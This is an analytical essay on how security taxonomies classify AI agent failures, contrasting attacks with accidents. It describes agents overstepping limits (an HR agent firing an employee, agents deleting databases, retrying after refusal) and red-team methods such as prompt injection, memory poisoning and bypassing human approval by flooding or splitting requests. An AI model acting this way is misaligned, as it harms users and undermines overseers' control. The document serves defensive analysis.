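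ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, has the same limit. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* explains how researchers linked VERIS categories to ATT&CK entries in 2021 and updated the links in 2023. They left out "error" and "environmental" because ATT&CK does not cover unintentional errors or natural disasters. An analyst can therefore look up matching ATT&CK techniques for a password-guessing attack recorded in VERIS, but not for a misaddressed email.

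According to *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, organisations use threat intelligence mainly to share what adversaries are doing, and they need common terms for it. Attack catalogues provide those terms, which is why they leave out accidents. The same paper notes that threats can also be accidental, environmental, political or economic, and that an organisation's leaders have to weigh these too. The omission of accidents from an attack catalogue doesn't mean that the rest of the security department can ignore them.

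Machine-learning research had its own branch focused on attackers before agents were common. This branch, adversarial machine learning, studies how attackers design inputs to fool a model or poison its training data. MITRE later built ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy of machine-learning failures was an exception because it listed unintentional failures as well as attacks.

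Some parts of computer security, but not all, therefore covered accidents before AI agents. Someone extending a risk assessment to agents can add Thursday's deletion as another kind of accident, but someone extending an attack catalogue can include it only by changing the catalogue's purpose. Much of the dispute over agents is about which of these to start from, and the history doesn't show which is better.

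### Agents as insiders

The closest human comparison to the shop's agent is an employee who does damage by mistake. Security teams use the term "insider threat" for a person with legitimate access who harms the organisation, and for a long time they mostly looked for thieves and saboteurs. *Unintentional Insider Threat Contributing Factors Observables and Mitigation Strategies* describes accidental insider threats as a largely unrecognized research topic. The paper builds on work by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

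In 2013, CERT's insider threat team proposed defining an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorized access and causes harm without malicious intent. The person's action or inaction must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems, or make serious future harm substantially more likely. The shop's agent is not an employee, contractor or partner, but on Thursday it met the rest of the definition. It used a valid account and its ordinary permissions, and its actions left the table empty.

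The comparison shows which defences are likely to fail. Checking passwords doesn't help when the account is genuine. Looking for bad intentions doesn't help either, because there are none, and Patil, Zavarsky and colleagues (2012) argued that models built to detect malicious employees would probably miss accidental insiders for this reason. They proposed fault tree analysis instead, which starts from the damage and works backwards through the combinations of events that could have caused it. In the shop's case, the agent picked the wrong table, its account allowed the deletion, and nobody asked for confirmation. Preventing any one of these would have saved the table.

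However, an insider can lack malicious intent even when there is an attacker. CERT's cases included employees who had fallen for an outsider's phishing email. By that standard, the agent was also an unintentional insider on Monday, when it obeyed the planted email. The label helps in choosing controls, but an investigator can't determine from it whether to look for an outside attacker.

Agents also differ from employees in accountability. A company can train an employee, warn her, or dismiss her for breaking her contract, but an agent has no contract. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability, and a "user" as the individual accountable for a set of activities. The shop can make its agent a principal by giving it an account, but a person or company still has to answer for what the agent does. Avižienis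 and colleagues faced a related difficulty when they separated people's accidents from incompetence, and thought a board of inquiry or a court might have to decide between them. Such a board can compare an engineer with others in her profession, but no similar standard exists yet for agents.

Agents may also probe a system in ways that few well-meaning employees would. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that flaws in access controls can go unnoticed because normal use rarely includes attempts to get in by improper routes. An agent that tries another route after being refused, as some did in the tests by Lee and colleagues, can make such attempts part of normal use. The shop might then discover a flaw in its permissions because its own agent has used it.

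An agent's mistakes can be easier to investigate and correct than an employee's because the agent can be copied. If the shop kept the record of the task and the same version of the model is still available, an investigator can run the agent on that record a hundred times and count how often it picks the wrong table. Nobody can do that with an employee, who will remember what happened the first time. Once the developer has corrected the model, every customer can get the correction.

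But copies can also share a mistake. Suppose a hundred shops have similarly confusing table names. If each has a clerk with a 1% chance of misreading the request, about one shop will lose its table. If the shops all use the same model instead, it might have the same 1% error rate across all requests but misread this wording nearly every time, and almost all the shops would lose their tables. NIST's list of accidents includes a hardware version of this problem, in which many disks fail because an organisation bought them at the same time from the same supplier.

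Shared mistakes also weaken the two-key rule, which protects against accidents only if the two keyholders are unlikely to make the same error. If the shop has a second copy of the agent approve every deletion, and that copy reads the same ambiguous sentence, it may well choose the same wrong table. An employee who knows which table is live would be a better second keyholder.

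## Where does Microsoft's taxonomy put these failures?

In Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures, the shop's Monday deletion, which an outsider's email triggered, matches a security entry called cross-domain prompt injection. Thursday's deletion matches a safety entry called misinterpretation of instructions. But Microsoft defines a security failure by the damage it does, and the shop lost the same rows on both days, so that definition doesn't separate the two. Other entries are just as hard to reconcile with the taxonomy's definitions. An older Microsoft taxonomy, which explicitly separated attacks from accidents, may be part of the explanation.

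### Sorting by intent in 2019

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard divided failures by intent. They called a failure intentional if an active adversary was trying to subvert the system, and unintentional if the system produced a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They listed 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones.

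Microsoft's taxonomy records whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but for all six unintentional failures it lists "safety of the system" instead. An accident therefore doesn't count as a loss of integrity, even if it corrupts data.

The taxonomy counts people as attackers even if they don't break into a system. The team judged that seven of the 11 attacks violate no traditional notion of access or authorization, because the attacker only sends queries, as any customer may. For example, someone needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. Only the person's purpose distinguishes this from accidental noise, which the team listed separately as "common corruption".

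Two of the unintentional failures, reward hacking and "side effects", anticipate problems with agents. Side effects occur when a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The team's example, borrowed from earlier safety research, is a cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over.

Microsoft used the taxonomy to change how it develops software, giving its engineers a threat model for machine-learning systems and its security responders a standard process for classifying reported flaws. But the responders' guide covered only half of the taxonomy, because it was limited to malicious behavior "that would result in a security incident and/or deployment of a fix" (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). A responder who received a report about the vase could have found a name for the failure in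 the taxonomy but no severity rating in the guide.

### The 2025 grid

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe their method as a failure mode and effects analysis. Reliability engineers use this technique to list the ways a system can fail, whether from a worn bearing or from sabotage, and work out the consequences of each.

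The team interviewed outside developers and consulted groups across Microsoft, including its research, security response and responsible AI teams. They reviewed the code and threat models of existing agents and tried to make some agents fail. They also considered agents that nobody had built yet, so an entry in the taxonomy doesn't prove that the failure had already happened. Microsoft later called this version "largely forward-looking".

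Microsoft's taxonomy no longer divides failures by intent. Bryan and colleagues define security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity "of the agentic AI system". Safety failures affect the responsible implementation of AI and typically harm users or society. The security definition doesn't require an attacker, but the example given is a failure that lets a threat actor alter what the system is trying to do. The safety example is a built-in bias that gives one group of users worse service.

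A second axis separates novel failures from existing ones. Novel failures are unique to agents and have no precedent in generative AI that isn't agentic. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. Together the two axes produce a grid of 27 entries:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Agent injection; compromise of an existing agent; impersonation of one agent by another; multi-agent jailbreaks; manipulation of the flow between agents; poisoning of the process that deploys new agents | Harmful content in messages between agents; unfair allocation among users; organizational knowledge loss; prioritization leading to user safety issues |
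| Existing | Excessive agency; loss of data provenance; insufficient isolation; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; cross-domain prompt injection; poisoning or theft of memory; poisoning of a knowledge base; bypassing of human approval; compromised or malicious tools | Misinterpretation of instructions; hallucinations; user impersonation; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; requests too unclear for meaningful consent; too little transparency and accountability |

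Microsoft's taxonomy omits goal drift and reward hacking, though reward hacking had its own entry in 2019. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless running the model as an agent adds something new. That may explain why reward hacking is missing, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out goal drift, which becomes a problem when agents work on long tasks.

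### Attackers in the security column

Fourteen of the 16 security entries involve a threat actor in the description, the sample scenario or both. Some of these failures could hardly happen without one. Agent injection, for example, means adding malicious agents to a system, and in one scenario a threat actor adds ten that all vote the same way.

Other entries concern problems that can also arise by accident, but Bryan and colleagues describe them as attacks. In resource exhaustion, a threat actor makes an agent use up shared computing capacity. In the scenario, a prompt makes the system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times. A bug that caused the same loop would also leave other users without service, but the description wouldn't cover it.

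The incorrect permissions category is similar. An agent has access that its users lack, and a threat actor exploits a flaw in the workflow to benefit from that access. Bryan and colleagues mention that permissions can combine across several agents and lead to "inadvertent data exposure", but only when explaining why the risk is growing.

Their account of prompt injection also applies when there is no attack. They attribute it to an agent's inability to tell instructions from data, so the agent may follow any instruction in a source, wherever it came from. Suppose the shop's manager emails a colleague, "Delete last year's orders when you get a chance", and the agent reads the message and obeys. The manager wasn't attacking anything or talking to the agent, but the mechanism is the same one that emptied the table on Monday.

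Insufficient isolation is a borderline case. Its description covers any agent whose actions reach systems, users or components outside its intended scope, without specifying a cause. But in its scenario, a threat actor's prompt makes the agent write malicious code that pulls data from a database. The description of multi-agent jailbreaks doesn't name a threat actor either, but a jailbreak is normally someone's attempt to get past a model's guardrails.

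That leaves two security entries with no attacker, excessive agency and loss of data provenance. In loss of data provenance, information loses its labels as it passes between agents. In the scenario for this entry, a system has controls that should keep classified data from the user, but the data loses its classified label between two agents, and the system shows it to the user while explaining a decision.

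None of the 11 safety entries needs an attacker. User impersonation, in which an agent passes itself off as a human, comes closest, since Bryan and colleagues note that somebody could abuse it for phishing. Knowing only whether an entry involves an attacker is therefore enough to guess its column correctly in 25 of 27 cases. The definitions sort failures by harm, but the grid looks much like the 2019 division by intent.

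This may be partly because attacks tend to damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, while accidents tend to hurt people in other ways. Parasocial relationships and bias amplification have little to do with data security, but some of the other safety scenarios involve it directly. In the entry on meaningful consent, an agent asks a user for permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should never have seen it. Like the missing label, this is a loss of confidentiality with no attacker, yet Bryan and colleagues put the missing label under security and the uninformative request under safety.

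### Three agents that did too much

Three scenarios test the definitions most clearly. In each, an agent takes a drastic step that nobody asked for. Bryan and colleagues offer them as illustrations and do not report that any happened.

| | HR agent | Storage agent | Table agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise a manager on helping an underperforming employee | Manage a database and make sure new entries go in | Carry out database actions; the user says "get rid of it" about one record |
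| What the agent did | Dismissed the employee without consulting the manager | Deleted every existing entry because space was running out | Deleted the whole table |
| Column | Security | Safety | Safety |
| Entry | Excessive agency | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Misinterpretation of instructions |
| Property lost | Integrity of the personnel records | Integrity and availability of the entries | Integrity and availability of the table |
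| Permission the task may not have needed | Ending someone's employment | Deleting entries in bulk | Deleting whole tables |

Applying the security definition can't produce this split. Whether any of the three cases meets the definition depends on what "the agentic AI system" includes. If the system is only the agent (the model, its scaffolding and its tools), none of the three systems lost anything, because each kept running as its builders had set it up and the damage fell on records outside it. All three would then be safety failures at most. If the system also includes the records the agent works on, all three are security failures.

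Drawing the system's boundary case by case doesn't help either. The storage agent exists to run its database, so the database can easily count as part of the system. The HR system looks more like a separate product that the agent could access. On that reading, the storage agent's deletion would be a security failure and the HR agent's dismissal a safety failure, but Bryan and colleagues classify them the other way around.

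The safety definition doesn't justify the split. Safety failures typically harm users or society, and only the HR scenario of the three has an identifiable victim, an employee who has lost a job. The other two describe damage to data and mention nobody harmed by it.

The storage agent may have been placed under safety because it shares an entry with an obvious safety failure. The entry covers agents that put their objective ahead of "the safety of users or other systems". In its second scenario, a laboratory agent with the task of producing a harmful compound carries out the experiment while people are in the room. It makes sense to list the two scenarios together because the mechanism is the same, but the entry as a whole can then have only one column. Sorting by harm would separate the erased database from the poisoned lab worker.

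Another possible defence is that the columns reflect who would fix the problem. Bryan and colleagues describe excessive agency as a fault in how people set an agent up, with too little "scoping and direction". Their HR agent had access to every function of the HR system, and restricting access is familiar work for a security engineer. Misinterpretation sounds like a weakness of the model, which a security engineer can't repair. The name "excessive agency" also came from OWASP's security list, so the entry may have stayed in the security column for that reason.

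Bryan and colleagues don't state this as their rule, and although it would be sensible, it wouldn't sort the failures cleanly. Restricting permissions would also have stopped the storage agent and the table agent. Databases commonly let an administrator permit an account to delete single rows but not tables. With that setting, the table agent could still have misread "it", but its command would have failed and the user would have had a chance to explain.

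The three entries also overlap because each describes a different aspect of a failure. The HR agent had excessive agency, put its objective of resolving the performance problem ahead of the employee's interests, and treated a request for advice as a request for action. A tester could reasonably record the dismissal under any of the three entries, two of which are in the safety column.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) traces both the HR dismissal and the deleted table to agents proceeding by default when they are uncertain. It also cites ToolEmu, a 2024 test with 144 cases in which a language model simulated the agent's tools. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and agents often went ahead despite ambiguous instructions from users who meant no harm.

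The diagnosis fits the table agent better than the HR agent. "Get rid of it" is ambiguous, and an agent that noticed this could have asked. In Bryan and colleagues' account, the HR agent decided that dismissal was the best solution. Teaching an agent to ask when it is unsure does little good if it is confident and wrong. Requiring a person's approval for certain actions would have stopped both agents, however sure they were.

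The whitepaper's advice is mostly the same for both columns. It recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own permissions, keeping agents away from parts of their environment they don't need, and using fixed rules to limit which tools they can use in a given situation. It also recommends keeping an audit trail and giving users enough information for informed consent. Except for the controls aimed at prompt injection and some of the advice on memory, these measures work about as well against a mistake as against an attack, so a developer who adopts them may not need to know which column a failure belongs to. The columns matter more to a company that has one team test for security failures and another for safety failures.

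### Misalignment with and without an attacker

Bryan and colleagues also list eight effects that failures can have. One is agent misalignment, in which an agent acts on a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want. They write that this can happen "benignly", through problems in datasets or models, or deliberately, through an attack on the agent's intent. This is the closest the taxonomy comes to treating an attack and a malfunction as two causes of the same effect.

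Bryan and colleagues don't follow through on the idea in the detailed entries. They assign effects only to the ten novel entries, and they list misalignment under all six novel security failures, each of which has an attacker in its scenario, but under none of the four novel safety failures. Even for the storage agent, they list only harm to users and loss of their trust, although an agent that erases a database to make room for new data is surely acting on a purpose its owner doesn't want.

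Another of the eight effects is an impact outside the agent's intended environment, which Bryan and colleagues say can be "benign or adversarial". None of the ten entries lists this effect. The eight effects also don't include the loss or corruption of data as such, even though the security definition depends on it. A team using the effects to rate the storage agent's failure would have to describe the missing records as harm to a user.

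The whitepaper's one experiment tests an attack. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent it a message whose hidden purpose was to make it remember to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. It forwarded four of ten relevant emails. In the other six cases, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the team changed the assistant's instructions to encourage checking, the forwarding rate rose above 80%. A developer might make the same change to stop the assistant from forgetting what it has learned, and would also double the attack's success rate. The whitepaper reports no comparable test of the storage agent or the table agent, so its examples of accidents remain hypothetical.

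### Version 2.0

Microsoft released version 2.0 in June 2026, with seven new categories. Four are the mandatory test classes: visual attacks, contaminated sessions, disclosure of internal design and goal hijacking. The other three are:

- agentic supply chain compromise, in which a tool, plugin or prompt template from an outside supplier carries instructions that change the agent's behavior;
- inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to another agent that doesn't check;
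- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

Microsoft describes six of the seven in terms of an adversary, a malicious component or a compromised agent. The seventh, disclosure of internal design, is a partial exception because an agent may reveal the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks for approval to a user who is only curious. But Microsoft is concerned that an attacker can use those details to plan a more precise attack.

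At least three of the new categories have counterparts without an attacker. Goal hijacking resembles goal drift, except that an attacker causes it by hiding instructions in what looks like part of the task. Session contamination requires an adversary to introduce misleading data early on, but an agent's own early mistake can bias later steps in the same way. So can another agent's drift, as in the handovers that Menon and colleagues tested. Inter-agent trust escalation requires a compromised agent that lies, but the specialist agent in Ma and colleagues' simulated company disclosed personnel records without anyone lying to it.

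The evidence behind version 2.0 helps explain this focus. Microsoft gives four reasons for the update, and the first two are mainly about insecure software. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, appeared in January 2026. An audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some disguised as trading bots to steal passwords. Researchers also published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025. The other two reasons are the arrival of agents that operate a screen and a year of red-team exercises against deployed agents.

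In those exercises, the testers succeeded most consistently at bypassing human approval. They flooded people with requests until people stopped reading them, exploited systems in which the model itself decides whether to ask, and split harmful actions into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several exercises, an outside message led to a serious result, such as data theft, with no human action after the agent was started. Prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning so that one successful injection could affect later sessions.

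This is stronger evidence than the interviews and forecasts behind the 2025 version, but Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving numbers, and it doesn't name the original predictions that the exercises falsified. More importantly, a red team's job is to attack, so a year of its work mostly finds attacks. The lack of a new category for accidents is therefore weak evidence that accidents are rare. Some members of the team had helped Shayegani and colleagues show that agents can delete files after a request that is merely ambiguous.

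In a separate exercise, Microsoft red-teamed a live internal platform on which more than 100 agents acted for different people, and found four risks that arise only when agents interact. In one, an attacker uses a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim. The attacker supplies only that claim, and other agents add to it until there is convincing but fabricated evidence for it. The false approval of an 18% discount in Ma and colleagues' simulation grew in much the same way, but from a manager's honest remark.

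Some of the new defences would still prevent accidents. Microsoft now recommends writing approval requests from the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. If the shop had followed this advice on Thursday, the employee would have seen a request to delete every row in `customers` before the deletion, and might have noticed that the name lacked `_test`. A request written by the agent would probably have described clearing out the test table, because that is what the agent was trying to do.

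Microsoft's announcement of version 2.0 does not mention excessive agency or any change to the safety column. It describes the update as seven added categories and a longer section on mitigations, which suggests that the older entries were not moved. If so, the HR agent's dismissal still falls under security, and the two database deletions still fall under safety.

Microsoft's security executives have recently described the problem more broadly. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced products for containing the risk from agents, so he had a commercial reason to emphasize it. The same month, Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* quoted Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security. She wrote that agents may not behave as intended, and may collude with other agents to reach their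 objectives, "without needing to be compromised". Most failures that fit her description are missing from the security column of the 2025 grid.

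## What does OWASP mean by excessive agency, and why did it rise to third place?

Microsoft took the name "excessive agency" from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks for software built on large language models (LLMs). In the 2026 edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Microsoft lists excessive agency under security, and its example is an agent that nobody attacked. OWASP states more explicitly in its definition that the cause doesn't matter.

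OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". One common trigger is hallucination, which can come from a harmless but badly written prompt or from a poor model. Another is prompt injection by a malicious user, a compromised tool or a compromised fellow agent. The definition therefore covers both of the shop's deletions, the one caused by Monday's planted email and the one caused by Thursday's misread request.

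OWASP places the fault in the software around the model. By its definition, the shop's agent had excessive agency from the day the shop installed it, before it deleted anything. OWASP calls this a vulnerability even if a bad guess is the only thing that ever goes wrong, whereas MITRE's definition requires something somebody can exploit.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP names three root causes of excessive agency. One is excessive functionality, which means that the agent's tools can do things the application doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. Or the developer may try a plugin, replace it with a better one and leave the old one connected.

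A tool has excessive permissions when its account on another system allows more than the tool needs. For example, a tool that only needs to read a database may log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete data. An application has excessive autonomy when it carries out high-impact actions that no person or system has checked, such as deleting a user's documents without asking.

The shop's agent had all three problems: a tool that accepted any database command, an account that could delete live customer records, and no confirmation step. Fixing any one of them could have saved the live table on Thursday, though a confirmation step would have worked only if an employee was paying attention.

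OWASP prefers controls that don't depend on anyone's judgment at the time of the action. It recommends that the database or other receiving system check whether an action is allowed, instead of leaving that check to the model.

Some of its other advice is less useful against mistakes. OWASP wants an agent to act with the rights of the user it works for, which stops an employee from reaching a colleague's files through the agent. But if Thursday's employee was allowed to delete live records, an agent with her rights could delete them too. OWASP also suggests rate limits, but only to reduce damage. They would slow an agent that deleted records one by one, but the shop's agent emptied the table with a single command.

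Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on restriction. He told the security company ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency — pointed at the right thing". He argues that a system can repair its own security flaws only if its AI has enough freedom to do so, and he expects restrictions to leave organisations with systems that are less capable and less secure.

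This objection is weak in the shop's case, where the task needed far less power than the agent had. It is stronger for agents with open-ended jobs, because excess is relative to what the task requires, and nobody can list in advance everything a repair agent will need to change. Asking a person to approve each risky step removes the need for that list, but Microsoft's testers found that people who get too many requests stop reading them.

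### The attacker in the example

OWASP's entry describes six example weaknesses without mentioning an attacker, but its one full scenario, under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios", includes one. In that scenario, a personal assistant has access to a mailbox to summarize incoming messages, but its plugin can also send mail. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the outsider.

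OWASP then shows how fixing any one root cause would prevent the theft. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or make the user press "send" on every message.

A similar scenario could occur without an attacker. A user asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the assistant also sends the supplier a reply that quotes prices from an internal discussion. Tools that can only read mail and read-only access would prevent this as reliably as they prevent the attack, and requiring the user to send replies manually would at least give them a chance to catch the mistake. The attacker is therefore not essential to the entry, but readers may remember the attack scenario better than the definition.

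Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, first describes unintended and unauthorized actions in neutral terms, then explains the danger through an attacker who uses prompt injection to trick the model. A tester following that explanation will plant hostile emails. The tester would also have to try vague requests from honest users to find the shop's Thursday problem.

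### From eighth place to third

Version 1.1 of the list, from 2023, ranked excessive agency eighth, according to the summary in *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*. The "2025" edition, which OWASP released in November 2024, ranked it sixth. OWASP (2026) published the current edition at the beginning of August 2026.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 |
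| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The application can do more damage than its task requires | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data that a model learns from or looks up | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Use of the model runs up uncontrolled costs or blocks other users | 10 | 6 |
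| Misinformation | A person or program acts on credible but wrong output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system that finds documents for the model leaks or returns corrupted material | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

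A broader definition doesn't explain the rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the same three kinds of output and the same three root causes for 2026. Although the whole document grew from 46 pages to 122, by the security firm Citadelo's count, *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a comparison of the editions by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, found no notable additions to the text on excessive agency. It concludes that a risk people had already foreseen has now appeared in practice.

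OWASP's stated reason for moving the entry up is similar. Deployed agents are where the damage is happening, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's close reading of the document. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that by 2026 it had become normal for them to have memory, file permissions and multistep tasks.

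More use can produce more damage even if each agent becomes safer. If ten times as many agents are running and each is half as likely to delete something important, there will still be five times as many deletions. The rank also depends on the other entries. Excessive agency overtook three of them, including improper output handling, which fell to last place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption climbed four places.

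### How OWASP ranked the risks

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built text classifiers to sort the records into categories. About 14% of the records had too little detail to classify, which left 6,639.

The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders said the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data shouldn't override the voters. They consider a one-quarter weight enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely.

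The percentages don't fully determine the result, because it matters what OWASP averaged. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP probably averaged something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or made allowances for what it thought the data had missed.

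The choice of voters matters too. Invicti describes them as hundreds of practitioners who attack and defend these systems daily. They are well placed to judge what attackers can do, but a company may never call them when its agent misreads a request and loses data that somebody then restores from a backup. Some also have a commercial interest in the subject. Wilson co-led the project while serving as chief AI officer of Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*).

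The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that they agree "most clearly" on this entry. Invicti repeats that judgment but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Both statements can be true if the vote and the data gave sensitive information disclosure the same place, and both favored moving excessive agency up. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the vote and the data were independent, because a widely reported incident can enter a database and also influence how people vote.

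### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to what it calls a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard against injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying that the count therefore "understates the risk".

This could well be true, since incident records mostly contain attacks that succeeded. But effort alone can't explain it. Practitioners also rank sensitive information disclosure near the top and presumably spend heavily on preventing it, yet it appears in the data about as often as they expect.

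It also isn't clear that models' defences against prompt injection are working. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, and Microsoft's red team found prompt injection to be the most reliable way into the agents it tested. If both are right, models have prevented few incidents by resisting the attack. Restricted permissions could still keep the number of incidents low, because a model that follows an injected instruction but has little access is unlikely to cause a reportable incident.

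Another possibility is that prompt injections appear in the data under other names. On Monday, a planted email made the shop's agent delete a table it should never have been able to delete. A classifier could reasonably file that under prompt injection or excessive agency. If the email had made the agent send out customer addresses instead, sensitive information disclosure would have been a third option.

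Public reports often describe the damage in more detail than the method, so sorting would tend to move cases from prompt injection into the other two categories. That would explain both prompt injection's low rank in the data and the high ranks of the other two, whereas the defense effect explains only the low rank. The argument is weaker if OWASP's classifiers could assign several categories to one incident.

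The count may also be lower because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, which a supplier can fix. Jason Soroko of Sectigo told ReversingLabs that the flaw behind prompt injection is architectural. A weakness that general may not get a separate record for every application that has it.

Figures on blocked attacks would help distinguish these explanations. If the defense effect is the main cause, companies should be stopping many injections, and those with weaker defenses should be suffering more successful attacks. Without such figures, OWASP has treated a low count as evidence of good defenses in one case and a high count as evidence of real danger in another. Both readings may be correct, but they make it hard for the data to show that practitioners worry too much about prompt injection.

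### Misinformation

The vote and the data differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom even though it was near the top in the incident records. OWASP moved it up from ninth to seventh.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition of misinformation is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, since its causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data.

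According to Invicti, the 2025 edition treated misinformation mostly as a problem of people trusting fluent text too much, while the new edition also covers output that goes straight into a tool call. In Invicti's example, a developer asks an assistant to check some code and report anything broken. The assistant invents a critical flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer may then spend three hours looking for it.

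This definition overlaps with excessive agency. On Thursday the shop's model mistook `customers` for the table the employee meant, and the agent acted on that error. The error fits misinformation, and the unnecessary power to act on it fits excessive agency. If the classifiers treated similar incidents inconsistently, neither category gives a full count of agents' mistakes.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* goes much further, saying that the most expensive failures in the incident record had no attacker and happened because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Mend.io, which sells tools for checking AI systems and the code they write, gives no cost figures. OWASP itself claims, in a passage Invicti quotes, that this kind of failure "lands more often than the vote assumes". That claim is about frequency, and many small failures could cost less in total than one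 stolen database.

Some cases of misinformation also involve an attacker. Someone can plant a false document for a model to find, and the model's answer will mislead a person who relies on it, just as if the model had invented the false information.

### What the incident records can show

Descriptions of the corpus differ on where the records came from. Invicti and Citadelo mention only public vulnerability databases, while Mend.io and ReversingLabs, which interviewed Wilson, also mention an AI-harm database. The fuller description is probably right, given Wilson's role in the project. It also better explains why misinformation ranked near the top, since a wrong answer is usually not the kind of exploitable flaw that vulnerability databases record.

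The ranking by incidents partly reflects how many records OWASP took from each kind of source, because the sources count different things. A vulnerability database may list a flaw that a researcher found and nobody used, while a harm database lists events in which something went wrong. A thousand more reports from the harm database would probably have raised misinformation further and lowered prompt injection, without any change in what was happening to companies.

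Both kinds of database could easily miss the shop's Thursday deletion. A vulnerability database would have little reason to list the shop's permissions, because they are its own configuration and not a flaw in a product that other people use. A harm database could include the deletion, but only if somebody reported it, and a shop that restored its table within an hour would probably tell nobody. Companies also keep quiet about attacks, so it is hard to say whether attacks or accidents are missing more often.

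The published descriptions of the corpus say that OWASP sorted the records by risk. None of them mentions a label for whether an attacker was involved, and the risk categories can't stand in for one:

- Excessive agency covers hallucinations and attacks by definition.
- Prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, can come from a legitimate user's input as well as a malicious person's.
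- Sensitive information disclosure typically begins when users accidentally give a model confidential data, according to the same article.
- Unbounded consumption can result from an attack or from an agent caught in a loop, and Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that the bill is much the same.

The ranking therefore can't show what share of AI incidents had no attacker, or whether accidents or attacks did more to raise excessive agency to third place. Misinformation's high position suggests that failures without an attacker are common in the records, but doesn't show how common they are.

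OWASP could collect one by adding a single question to each record, as VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's breach reports, already does. Many AI incident reports may lack the detail needed to answer it, but a count of "unknown" answers would also be informative.

### The model as component and as actor

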